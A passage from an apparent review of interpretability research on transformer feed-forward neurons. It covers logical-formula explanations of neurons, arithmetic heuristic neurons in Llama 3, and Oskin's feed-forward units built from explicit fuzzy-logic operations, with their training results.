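In a language model, however, a and b are readings of the residual stream and can take many values. With a = 1.6 and b = 0, the left-hand neuron outputs 0.1, so it fires although B is absent. With a = 3 and b still 0, it outputs 1.5, three times as much as when both operands are present at normal strength. It can also fail to fire when both are weakly present, since a = b = 0.7 gives zero. The right-hand neuron has a similar fault, since it outputs 0.1 at a = 1.6 and b = 1 even though B is present.

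Both neurons compute a weighted sum with a threshold, which matches a logical operation only over a limited range of inputs. If a and b stay between 0 and 1, the left-hand neuron fires only when both exceed 0.5, and the right-hand neuron fires only when a is above 0.5 and b is below 0.5. A designer can enforce this range, as in the built layers of the next section, but ordinary training does not.

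A gated neuron that computes silu(a) × b avoids one of these faults, because its output is zero whenever b is zero. But a strong A can still make up for a weak B. For example, the output is 0.73 when both readings are 1, and 0.79 when a = 4 and b = 0.2. Tests of an AND neuron should therefore use operands at the strengths they have in real text.

### Logical formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed an automatic search for such rules. They did not study transformers. One of their networks classified photographs of scenes, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another. The search works as follows:

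1. Record whether the neuron is active or inactive on each part of an image, or on each pair of sentences.
2. Compare this record with labelled concepts, such as "water" or "blue", and keep the ten that match best.
3. Extend these with further concepts, using "and", "or" and "not", and again keep the ten best formulas.
4. Repeat up to a maximum length.

The match score is the number of cases where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a neuron is active in 80 cases, the formula is true in 100, and both hold in 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5.

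In the image network, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas help, but 0.099 is still low. At that score, a neuron and a formula that cover the same number of cases have only about 18 percent of those cases in common. Some improvement was inevitable, because the search over longer formulas includes all the shorter ones.

Mu and Andreas looked at 128 of the image neurons and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated ones. Ten neurons had formulas like "A and not B", for example "(water or river) and not blue". Others needed a formula only because the list of concepts lacked the right one. One neuron's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but the neuron appeared to detect vertical rails, which had no label.

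The water neuron contributed to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". This is part of a four-combination test, since it changes one operand and keeps the other. But they edited the picture rather than the neuron's reading, so the edit could have acted through other neurons. The same edit also changed the predictions of networks that do not contain this neuron, which suggests that many networks learned the same association from the training data.

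The sentence network is closer to our subject because the neurons studied are ReLU units in a feed-forward layer. The network takes a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. One neuron mainly detects "man" in the premise without "man" in the hypothesis, although its full formula has extra terms and scores only 0.123. Another detects "nobody" in the hypothesis, scores 0.465, and supports "contradiction". Mu and Andreas used this second neuron to construct an error. Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly predicted a contradiction.

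The better a formula matched a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (r = −0.60). In the image network the correlation was positive (r = 0.31). This is probably because judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting words, so the neurons with simple rules were mostly shortcuts.

Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that these formulas describe only the highest activations, so they search for formulas over several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is certain to find the best formula, which a search that keeps only a few candidates can miss. Neither change helps if the relevant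 concept has no label.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic makes these tests easier, because researchers know the operands and can vary them freely. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. Their main results are for Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads carry the operands and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough for correct answers when the other neurons in these layers are held at their average activations.

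Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, for example on whether the first number is even, and often writes information for later layers instead of promoting an answer.

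Such rules can combine by addition. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds 1 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, gains 3, and every other number gains at most 2. If the logits started out equal, the model would output 158. None of the three neurons computes the subtraction exactly, but adding their outputs and taking the highest score has the same effect as requiring all three conditions.

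To classify neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit each type of heuristic. They labeled a neuron with a type if the overlap was above 0.6. This method labeled 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation. They had defined the types after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

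Removing neurons provides better evidence. When the team zeroed all the neurons with a given label, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the label, and by less on other prompts. They then worked out which heuristics should apply to single prompts and removed neurons with those labels. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with labels that did not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons a calculation needs, which is a strong result for a composed operation. However, these removals do not show which later neurons use the information from the indirect heuristics.

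Llama 3 8B's mistakes show that knowing which rules apply to a prompt is not enough to predict the answer. On average, the prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than those it got right, but those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. An account of the operation must therefore include how strongly each neuron fires and how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

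The heuristics develop gradually. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. They found that the heuristic neurons that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution at each earlier stage.

### Digits or heuristics

A neuron can fit more than one rule. If all results have three digits, a neuron that fires on results from 900 to 999 also fits the rule "fires when the hundreds digit is 9". Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that many of the heuristics are parts of a more orderly method, with separate groups of neurons computing the units, tens and hundreds.

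They looked for neurons whose activation distinguishes between different sums in one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 3 + 4 in the units. They then tested each group with interchange interventions. For example, the model calculates 347 + 231 = 578 while its units neurons take their activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons determine only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The researchers measured the probability of all eight ways to mix the digits of the two answers. The table gives the percentage of 200 additions in which the model's answer changed to the intended mixture, using the best cut-off for membership in each group:

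| Neurons replaced | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51 | 24 | 44 |
| Tens | 33 | 15 | 54 |
| Hundreds | 68.5 | 33.5 | 51.5 |

These changes are too specific to be general damage. Replacing the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended mixture by 46 percentage points, while the six other mixtures that used a digit from the source gained about 7 points in total. But the original answer lost 77 points, so about 25 points went to numbers outside the eight mixtures, which means the digit groups are an approximate description at best.

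The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60 percent of the neurons in each layer belong to at least one of the groups for addition. A group of this size may have a readable function even if most of its neurons do not.

The main experiments excluded sums in which a digit carries over. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model 347 + 231 but set its units neurons to their values from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a one. The probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose much more than the probability of 582, which has both. Some other part of the model must therefore handle the carry, so the digit groups do not yet fully explain how the model adds.

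Baeumel and colleagues also examined the neurons that best distinguished digit sums, and found several of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns among them. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The study was small, but it suggests that the two accounts are compatible. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for sums ending in a particular digit would also fit both accounts.

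### The same sum in words and code

A rule for addition should hold when the problem is written in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models by presenting the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three.

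The shared neurons were important in every format. In the 8B model, keeping roughly the 100 to 500 top-ranked neurons per layer and setting the other late neurons to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. As in the earlier study, the attention heads and early layers worked normally.

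Next, the researchers took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of separate circuits.

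The transfer is weaker evidence about how the neurons compute. The activations came from late layers of a run that had already found the right answer to the same problem, so they probably encoded that answer. The result shows that the shared neurons can pass on an answer in any of the formats, but not that they use the same rules to compute it.

The labels provide a more direct check, and they carry over between formats less well than the neurons' importance does. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and between 20 and 25 percent for the other operations. Exact agreement is a strict standard because a neuron can have several labels, and the label sets for two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. But the types are also broad, so a neuron that responded to results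 from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 600 to 700 in code would count as consistent because both are result ranges.

### A program for GPT-2 Small's last layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tries to describe a whole feed-forward block, the last one in GPT-2 Small, as a short program. Balogh names 27 of the block's 3,072 neurons: seven "consensus" neurons and 20 that form an "exception handler". The handler includes one exception neuron, N2123, which marks 11.3 percent of tokens as exceptions by activating strongly.

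In outline, the pseudocode counts how many consensus neurons fire and checks whether N2123 is strongly active. If it is, three groups of neurons adjust the prediction. The remaining neurons, about 3,040 of them, strengthen or weaken signals that attention has already supplied. The table shows each group's share of the block's output on exceptions, and how much the model's perplexity changes when Balogh sets the group to zero. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so an increase means worse predictions.)

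| Group in the exception handler | Neurons | Described function | Share of output | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, including N2123 | 5 | Pushes towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

Balogh calls this program "diagnostic, not causal". N2123 indicates what kind of token the model is processing, but it does not control what the other neurons do. In an ordinary program, changing the condition of an "if" statement changes which instructions the computer carries out, whereas setting N2123 to zero changes GPT-2's perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. Balogh compares the neuron to a vote counter, whose removal would not change the election.

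The architecture also prevents N2123 from directly switching the other 26 neurons on or off, because all the neurons in a feed-forward block read the same state and write at the same time. When they fire together, it is because they respond to similar inputs. The pseudocode therefore summarizes which neurons tend to be active together, although its "if" suggests that one neuron controls the others.

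Some of the correlations are strong. In earlier work, Balogh found that the exception neuron's firing rate fell by 94.3 percentage points as agreement among the consensus neurons increased. One pair of core neurons fires on almost exactly the same tokens, with an overlap of 0.998. Two independent neurons that each fire 95 percent of the time would have an overlap of about 0.90. The highest overlap in an untrained model was 0.53.

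Other parts of the program have less support. N611, a differentiator, fires on 67.2 percent of all tokens and on 71.8 percent of those where the exception neuron fires. For 15 of the other named neurons, the firing rate on those tokens differs from its usual value by no more than about 2 percent of that value. These counts include weak activations, and the neurons might still fire more or less strongly when the exception neuron fires. But "if exception, then these neurons" poorly describes when they are active.

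The number of consensus neurons that fire helps predict whether the block is useful. When none of the seven fires, the block raises the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187. The average gain falls to 0.014 when four fire. When five or more fire, the block lowers the probability slightly, by 0.020 when all seven do. Balogh concludes that the block does harm when consensus is high, but even with all seven active, it moved the correct token into first place more often (7,674 times) than out of it (3,530 times).

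Balogh also used the program to question the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT. He applied their method to the last block of GPT-2 Small for 20 factual prompts, and the method selected many of the same named neurons for nearly every fact. Setting each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. In this block, at least, high attribution scores did not identify neurons that store the fact. The result is only weak evidence about BERT, which has a different architecture and training task, or about earlier layers of GPT-2.

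The program covers only a small part of the behaviour it describes. Zeroing all 20 handler neurons raises perplexity by 2.1 percent, from 31.79 to 32.44. Most of the information about which word to predict lies outside the 27 named neurons. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers and tested only one model, using Wikipedia text.

### Building a circuit across two layers

Oskin studies composition by building a small circuit inside a trained model from a new attention head and a new feed-forward neuron. The head, in layer 8, detects the token "did" and writes a mark into the residual stream. The neuron, in layer 10, reads the mark and promotes "good". The mark is a random direction that nothing else in the model has learned to read.

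The neuron has to stay silent when the mark is absent. In ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the bias does this job, but Oskin's model has no biases. He therefore uses a direction u in the neuron's input that is nearly constant, so that u · x is about 1 for every token. Replacing the read vector r with

r − t u

lowers the dot product by about t. Oskin chooses t by measuring how strongly r responds at positions where the neuron should not fire.

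At positions where the head fires, "good" rises from rank 920 to rank 3 in the model's predictions. Elsewhere its rank barely changes, from 1,751 to 1,816. The edit raises the model's overall loss by 0.111 nats. Oskin also tested 24 other token combinations, with circuits that should respond only if a chosen token has occurred earlier in the text. The target word's median rank was 29 where the token had occurred and 4,970 where it had not. In 54 percent of the combinations, the target could reach the top ten without the loss rising by more than 10 percent.

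A further experiment tests the link between a write in layer 8 and a reading neuron in layer 10. With neither in place, the target word keeps its normal rank. The write alone promotes the word by a factor of 1.1, the neuron alone by 1.0 (no change), and the two together by 3.5. Nearly all of the effect therefore depends on having both, as expected if the neuron uses the write.

The circuit depends heavily on an accurate read vector, which Oskin calculates from the average change in the neuron's input when the mark is present. With measurements at only two positions, the target ranked 5.1 times higher where it should appear than elsewhere, compared with 71.6 times higher with the full sample. A direction that looks right in the earlier layer is not enough, because the layers between it and the neuron add their own response to that direction.

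### Driving a trained neuron from below

Oskin also tested neurons that the model had learned by itself. One, in layer 10, has a write vector that favours "around". He changed the residual stream at layer 8 by adding the direction that this neuron reads, without installing any new component. The neuron's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and "around" moved from rank 1,116 to 32.

To find out how much of this effect passed through the neuron, he repeated the experiment with its write vector set to zero. "Around" then moved only from rank 981 to rank 869. The share that passed through the neuron is

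1 − (981 − 869) / (1,116 − 32) = 0.90

Across twelve neurons, the share was 86 percent. It fell to 55 percent when Oskin estimated the direction from the neurons' activations instead of taking it from their weights. Random directions affected neither the neurons nor their target words. The read vector therefore describes well what drives these neurons from two layers below, and their writes have the named effect.

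However, Oskin selected neurons whose write vectors clearly favour one token, so the share could be lower for typical neurons. An increase of 24 standard deviations is also far outside the normal range. Because the researcher supplied the write at layer 8, the experiment does not show that any earlier component normally supplies it.

Building a composition shows that the architecture can support it and that the tests can detect it when the correct answer is known, but not that training produces the same kind of circuit. A built circuit can use a direction of its own, whereas a learned one may have to share its directions with many other features. To establish a learned composition, researchers would need to find the component that drives the neuron on ordinary text, and show that changing what that component writes changes the neuron's activation and then the prediction. Researchers have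 found some examples of this kind. Oskin cites work by Neo and colleagues, who found attention heads in trained models that detect a context and activate a later neuron that promotes a suitable token.

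## Feed-forward layers built from explicit logical operations

An ordinary neuron computes "A and not B" only if training gives it suitable weights, and only while its inputs stay within a certain range. A designer can instead fix the rule before training and let the model learn what A and B stand for, so nobody has to work out the rule from the neuron's behaviour. A and B still need names, and the designer has to show that the model uses the rule and predicts text about as well as an ordinary model.

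Two earlier designs changed the feed-forward layer for similar reasons. Softmax Linear Units encourage each neuron to respond to one feature, and bilinear layers simplify the arithmetic so that the weights show how inputs combine.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

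SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the layer's dot products, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The softmax gives most of its weight to the largest entries. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) passes almost unchanged, as (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore keeps its strength if it activates one neuron strongly, but loses most of it if it is spread over many neurons. This should lead the model to represent each feature with its own neuron.

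On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a normalization step after the activation. They then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, using 60 neurons from each model. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron's top examples without knowing which model it came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. At sizes up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in ordinary models and 60 percent in SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance.

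The normalization step may have reintroduced the mixed features. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so a pattern that the softmax has made small can become large again. One of the researchers sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalization than before it. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalization would miss these features, which the model may depend on. The team also became more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability, which is based only on the strongest activations.

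### Bilinear layers

A bilinear neuron is a gated neuron without silu, so its activation is (w · x)(v · x). In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) multiply out this product to get one coefficient for every pair of input coordinates. These coefficients describe the layer exactly for any text.

Suppose w reads feature a and v reads feature b, so that the neuron computes ab. This is the same as

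ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

If only a is present, at strength 1, both terms are 1/4 and cancel. If both features are present at that strength, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the neuron behaves like "a and b". Pearce and colleagues find such squares with an eigendecomposition, a standard way to turn a table of pairwise coefficients into a sum of squares.

In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a circuit of this kind for negation. When a word such as "not" occurs together with a feature that favours negative words, the circuit promotes words such as "good". Either input alone has little effect. Two squared terms, one added and one subtracted, reproduce the circuit's output fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66.

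The researchers chose this example by hand, and they needed SAEs to identify the circuit's input and output features. The product also differs from a logical operation because a and b can take any value. If both are −1, the output is 1, the same as when both are present. With the same amount of data, a bilinear model performed slightly worse than one with SwiGLU (a loss of 1.337 compared with 1.321), and with the same training time the two were almost equal.

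### A unit with two operands

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, from June 2026, Oskin keeps the multiplication but confines both readings to the range between 0 and 1. Each unit has two read vectors, one from the matrix Wa and one from Wb:

A = sigmoid(Wa x),  B = sigmoid(Wb x)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) for a reading r, turns large negative readings into numbers near 0 and large positive ones into numbers near 1. It turns a reading of zero into 0.5. The unit then computes two products, each with its own write vector:

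AB, for "A and B"

A(1 − B), for "A and not B"

These rules come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The table shows what one unit does with different readings.

| Reading for A | Reading for B | A | B | AB | A(1 − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

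A determines how much the unit writes, and B determines which of the two write vectors it mostly uses. Because A can't exceed 1, a very high reading for A can't make up for a missing B the way it can in a ReLU neuron. If the reading for A were 100 and the reading for B were −3, AB would still be only 0.05.

The last row shows a unit whose second operand carries no information. If training shrinks B's read vector to zero, B is 0.5 on every text and both products equal A/2. The unit then adds A times the average of its two write vectors, so it acts as a gate with a single operand. A bilinear neuron can't reduce to one operand this way, because a read vector of zero makes its output zero.

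This fallback is useful for training but complicates the claim that every unit is a logical operation. A unit whose B never changes still fits the formula A(1 − B), but it does nothing that an ordinary neuron couldn't do. Oskin notes in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that such a unit also uses twice as many input weights as an ordinary neuron, and half of them are idle.

### The cost in language performance

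Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model, the size of GPT-2 small, and compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same web text. Each layer of the ordinary model has 3,072 GELU neurons. Each layer of the new model keeps 2,304 of them, or 75 percent, and replaces the other 768 with 384 logical units. A logical unit has two read vectors and two write vectors, which is as many parameters as two ordinary neurons have, so the layers are the same size.

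The GELU neurons are there for stability, because layers without them failed in training. The write vectors of the logical units start at zero, so the model begins as a somewhat narrower ordinary model, and training brings in the logical units only if they reduce the loss.

| | Ordinary model | With logical units |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity after one pass through the data | 19.00 | 19.11 |
| Perplexity after two passes | 18.32 | 18.36 |
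| BLiMP accuracy after one pass | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| BLiMP accuracy after two passes | 82.3% | 79.0% |

The 0.11 difference in perplexity is well within normal variation. When Oskin later trained the ordinary model from several random starts, the successful runs ranged from 19.00 to 19.65.

BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Here the gap between the models widened from 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The model with logical units did worse on 36 of the 67 sentence types and better on 22. Its weak areas included words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative word or a question to be acceptable, so explicit negation in the units didn't make the model better at handling negation in grammar.

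Oskin attributes the deficit to how the units use their parameters. Since AB + A(1 − B) = A, the two products contain only two independent quantities, A and AB. The unit can't pass on B by itself, whereas two GELU neurons can detect two unrelated features. This explanation is plausible, but he trained only one model of each kind, so some of the deficit could come from the random initialization.

### The parity probe

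If most text makes little use of products, the units might still help with a task that requires them. Oskin tested this with parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For two bits, the answer is

A(1 − B) + B(1 − A)

which two logical units can compute. Parity is hard to approximate from separate features, because changing any one bit always reverses the answer.

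He trained small networks without attention on strings of up to 12 bits. The table gives the longest string on which each type of network reached at least 75 percent accuracy, averaged over five random starts. All the networks had hidden layers of width 256.

| Type of unit | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Product of two unbounded readings | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
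| AB only, with A and B between 0 and 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| AB and A(1 − B) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

With one layer, the logical units reached 8 bits even at a width of 16, while GELU networks reached at most 7 at any width up to 256. At width 256, the logical units' one-layer advantage is two bits, one from multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 and the other from the explicit "not B". The unbounded products do badly in a single layer but improve with depth, because each further layer can double the number of bits they multiply together.

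With three or four layers, the difference between the types almost disappears, so the benefit is limited to shallow networks on a task chosen because it suits multiplication. This result doesn't show that a language model with logical units would reason better.

### Few units use both operands

In the language model, the logical units contribute 30 to 47 percent of each feed-forward layer's output, but hardly any of them combine two informative operands. Oskin looked for units in which A fires selectively and B is sometimes high and sometimes low when A fires. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 logical units met this standard, almost all of them in the first layer.

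In the clearest example, A fires on 8.5 percent of tokens, including "the", commas and line breaks. The "A and B" output responds to such function words and punctuation, and the "A and not B" output responds to content words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". Other readable units detect sentence boundaries or separate the syntax of computer code from the names in it. Readable units are uncommon even in the first layer, where B made almost no difference in 221 of the 257 active units.

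Oskin also measures two-operand logic by the average value of AB, which is 0.134 in the first layer and no more than 0.04 in the deeper layers he lists. This is weaker evidence, because AB also rises whenever A does. In the first layer, A averages 0.286 and B averages 0.484. Their product is 0.138, so we would expect an average AB of about 0.134 even if B never changed.

The same problem affects his finding that two-operand logic erodes during language training. The average of AB in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the data. He concludes that the units relaxed into single-operand gates because predicting the next word seldom rewards using a second operand. But a fall in A alone would also lower the average.

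On parity, the trend went the other way, and the evidence is better. Across 15 runs, Oskin measured the share of units that used both operands and aligned the runs at the moment each network learned the task. At that point the share jumped from 0.6 to 47.5 percent, so training can make these units do real logic when the task requires it. The language model had few strict units at the end of training, so it contained little such logic by then, but it is less certain that it once contained much more.

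### Removing units and removing features

Even the readable units have little effect on the loss individually. When Oskin removed the output of the unit that separates function words from content words, or reversed its B operand, the loss changed by less than 0.001 nats. Removing all the logical units in the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a ninth. Removing all the logical units in any single deeper layer had only a small effect.

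For comparison, he removed all the logical units from every layer, which raised the loss by 5.16 nats. Removing the same number of ordinary neurons instead raised it by 4.63 nats, so at the end of training the logical units were only slightly more important than the ordinary neurons. Because this comparison covers all layers together, it doesn't show whether removing ordinary neurons from the first layer alone would do as much damage as removing the logical units there.

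Single units matter so little because many units write the same information. Oskin therefore removed a feature's direction from the first layer's entire output. For an output y and a direction d of length 1, this leaves

y − (y · d) d

Removing the direction d = (1, 0) from y = (3, 4), for example, leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction that separates function words from content words raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the figure was 228.

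The model evidently uses both features, but these results provide less support for reading the units as logical operations. The removed direction includes contributions from every unit in the layer, and the test doesn't check how any of them combines A with B. A random direction is also a weak baseline, since much of what it removes may be irrelevant to the prediction. The damage was not very specific either. For the function-word direction, the loss at function words was 1.6 times the loss elsewhere. The ratio was 4.2 for the direction that marks sentence boundaries.

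### A unit that remembers recent words

The logical units combine features at one position, but much of the grammar that the model handled badly depends on earlier words. Attention can supply information about those words, and Oskin also added units to the feed-forward layer to keep it. Each new unit represents whether a feature has occurred at some earlier position, so he called them quantifiers, after the logical phrase "there exists".

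At position t, such a unit first computes a single operand Mₜ between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid as before. It then updates its memory:

Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γ Eₜ₋₁)

The unit keeps the larger of the current value and a faded version of its previous memory. Each unit learns its own number γ, which sets how fast the memory fades. A second version keeps a running average instead of a maximum. Both versions write to the residual stream at every position. Because the units carry memory from one position to the next, the layer does not process each position separately, unlike an ordinary feed-forward layer.

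All the units began with γ close to 0.99, which gives a memory a half-life of about 69 tokens. Training shortened the median half-life to 1.52 tokens, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.63. At that value, an activation of 0.95 fades to 0.60 after one token and 0.38 after two. Only about one unit in 1,500 ended with a γ above 0.9, and the longest half-life was about 18 tokens.

The quantifiers improved the model's grammar. After one pass through the data, BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.8 percent to 79.5 percent with memories that never faded, and to 80.0 percent with learned fading. It reached 81.0 percent when the model could also adjust the strength of the quantifiers in each layer, slightly above the ordinary model's 80.7 percent. After two passes, the ordinary model scored higher, at 82.3 percent to 81.0 percent.

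The gains increase steadily across the three versions, so they are less likely to be due to chance, but each figure comes from a single run. Oskin had not yet checked whether the improvement came from the sentence types that had caused the trouble. He also reports that two-operand logic moved into deeper layers instead of eroding. His evidence is again the average of AB, which fell from 0.059 to 0.037 in the first layer and rose from 0.011 to 0.018 in layer 9.

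### Four licensing detectors

The most readable units in the study are quantifiers in a late layer. Oskin calls them licensing detectors because they respond to words that license another word, that is, make it grammatical or likely (as "rather" does for "than").

| Construction | Words that activate the unit | Words it promotes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "more", "rather" | "than" | 0.95 on "rather" |
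| Passive | "made", "caused" | "by" | 0.72 on "made" |
| Direction | "turning", "put" | "into" | 0.84 on "turning" |
| Alternatives | "neither", "either" | "or", "nor" | 0.57 on "neither" |

The comparison unit's activation averages 0.05 on "than" and 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less". Someone who named the unit from its write vector alone would correctly identify what it promotes but not what it detects. Similar detectors appeared in both models with learned fading.

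Oskin argues that the half-life of about 1.5 tokens matches the distance between the two words, one or two tokens in the examples he examined. The match is looser than it seems, because a model predicts each word from the position before it. In "rather than", the model is still at "rather" when it predicts "than", so the unit needs no memory. In "turning them into", the activation has to last for one token. At the median decay rate, it would drop from 0.84 to about 0.53, which could still help predict "into".

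These four units have clear labels on both the input and output sides, but the evidence comes from their activations and the logit lens, and the paper reports no ablation of them. They are the best examples in a study of logical units, but their rule, "M occurred recently", has only one operand and so doesn't combine A with B.

Oskin estimates that about 2 percent of the model's parameters have a nameable function, or 4 percent if the GELU neurons are left out. Among the logical and quantifier units, the share with a nameable function is close to zero in most early and middle layers and reaches 25.6 percent in the last. The logit lens works best near the output, which probably explains part of this rise and is one reason Oskin treats his estimate as a lower limit. However, he made the estimate without intervening on the units to check whether their apparent names are correct.

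### Training fails above an equal share

A model built entirely from logical units would have a stated rule for every feed-forward unit, but Oskin (June 2026) could not train one. He varied the share of each layer's parameters given to quantifier-free logical units and stopped a run when its perplexity suddenly rose above 100. A full run took about 273,000 steps.

| Share of logical units | Result |
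|---|---|
| 25% | Completed |
| 50% | Completed, with a perplexity of 21.6 |
| 75% | Failed at about 136,000 steps |
| 90% | Failed at about 24,000 steps |
| 95% | Failed at about 32,000 steps |
| 100% | Failed at about 16,000 steps |

The failures came with little warning. In the run with 75 percent logical units, perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps, while the running average that researchers usually watch rose only from 92 to 94. The overall share of logical units is not the only factor, because a model with them in its first layer alone also failed, at step 202,000, even though they made up a small part of the network.

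Oskin first suspected that the units were writing too much to the residual stream. Limiting the size of each layer's output only delayed the failure of the fully logical model from about 16,000 to 19,000 steps. Adding a linear path around the units delayed it to 69,000. He now suspects the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is A(1 − A), where A is its output, so the slope is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but about 0.01 when A is 0.99. By the end of training, about half of the operands were in these flat regions, where the training signal is weak and changes abruptly. He has not confirmed that this causes the failures.

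Each row of the table is a single run, so the exact limit is uncertain. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin found that three of eight ordinary models also trained badly, ending with perplexities between 21.6 and 39.5. By that standard, the model with 50 percent logical units was already poor. But all four runs above 50 percent collapsed, which is unlikely to be chance. Oskin later added a training objective and trained fully logical models from eight random starts without a failure, so the limit depended on the training method.

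Those later runs, by the same author, are the closest thing to a replication so far. No independent team appears to have repeated the June experiments. The language models in them are no larger than GPT-2 small, so it isn't known whether licensing detectors would also form in models with billions of parameters.

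## Reading predictions from the built models

A logical unit has a known rule, but the rule explains a prediction only if people can also tell what the operands A and B respond to. In the June 2026 model, they mostly couldn't. In *Legible-by-Construction* (July 2026), Oskin therefore added training penalties that push operands towards clear yes-or-no values. He also gave the attention heads the same two products, AB and A(1 − B), and then explained a prediction by naming the units behind it. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, from the same month, he fixed a fault in the penalties and tested what the resulting units could be used for. All these models are about the size of GPT-2 small.

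### Penalties on the operands

Training adds two terms to the usual loss, where v stands for the value of one operand at one token:

sparsity = 0.001 × Σ v

crispness = 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v)

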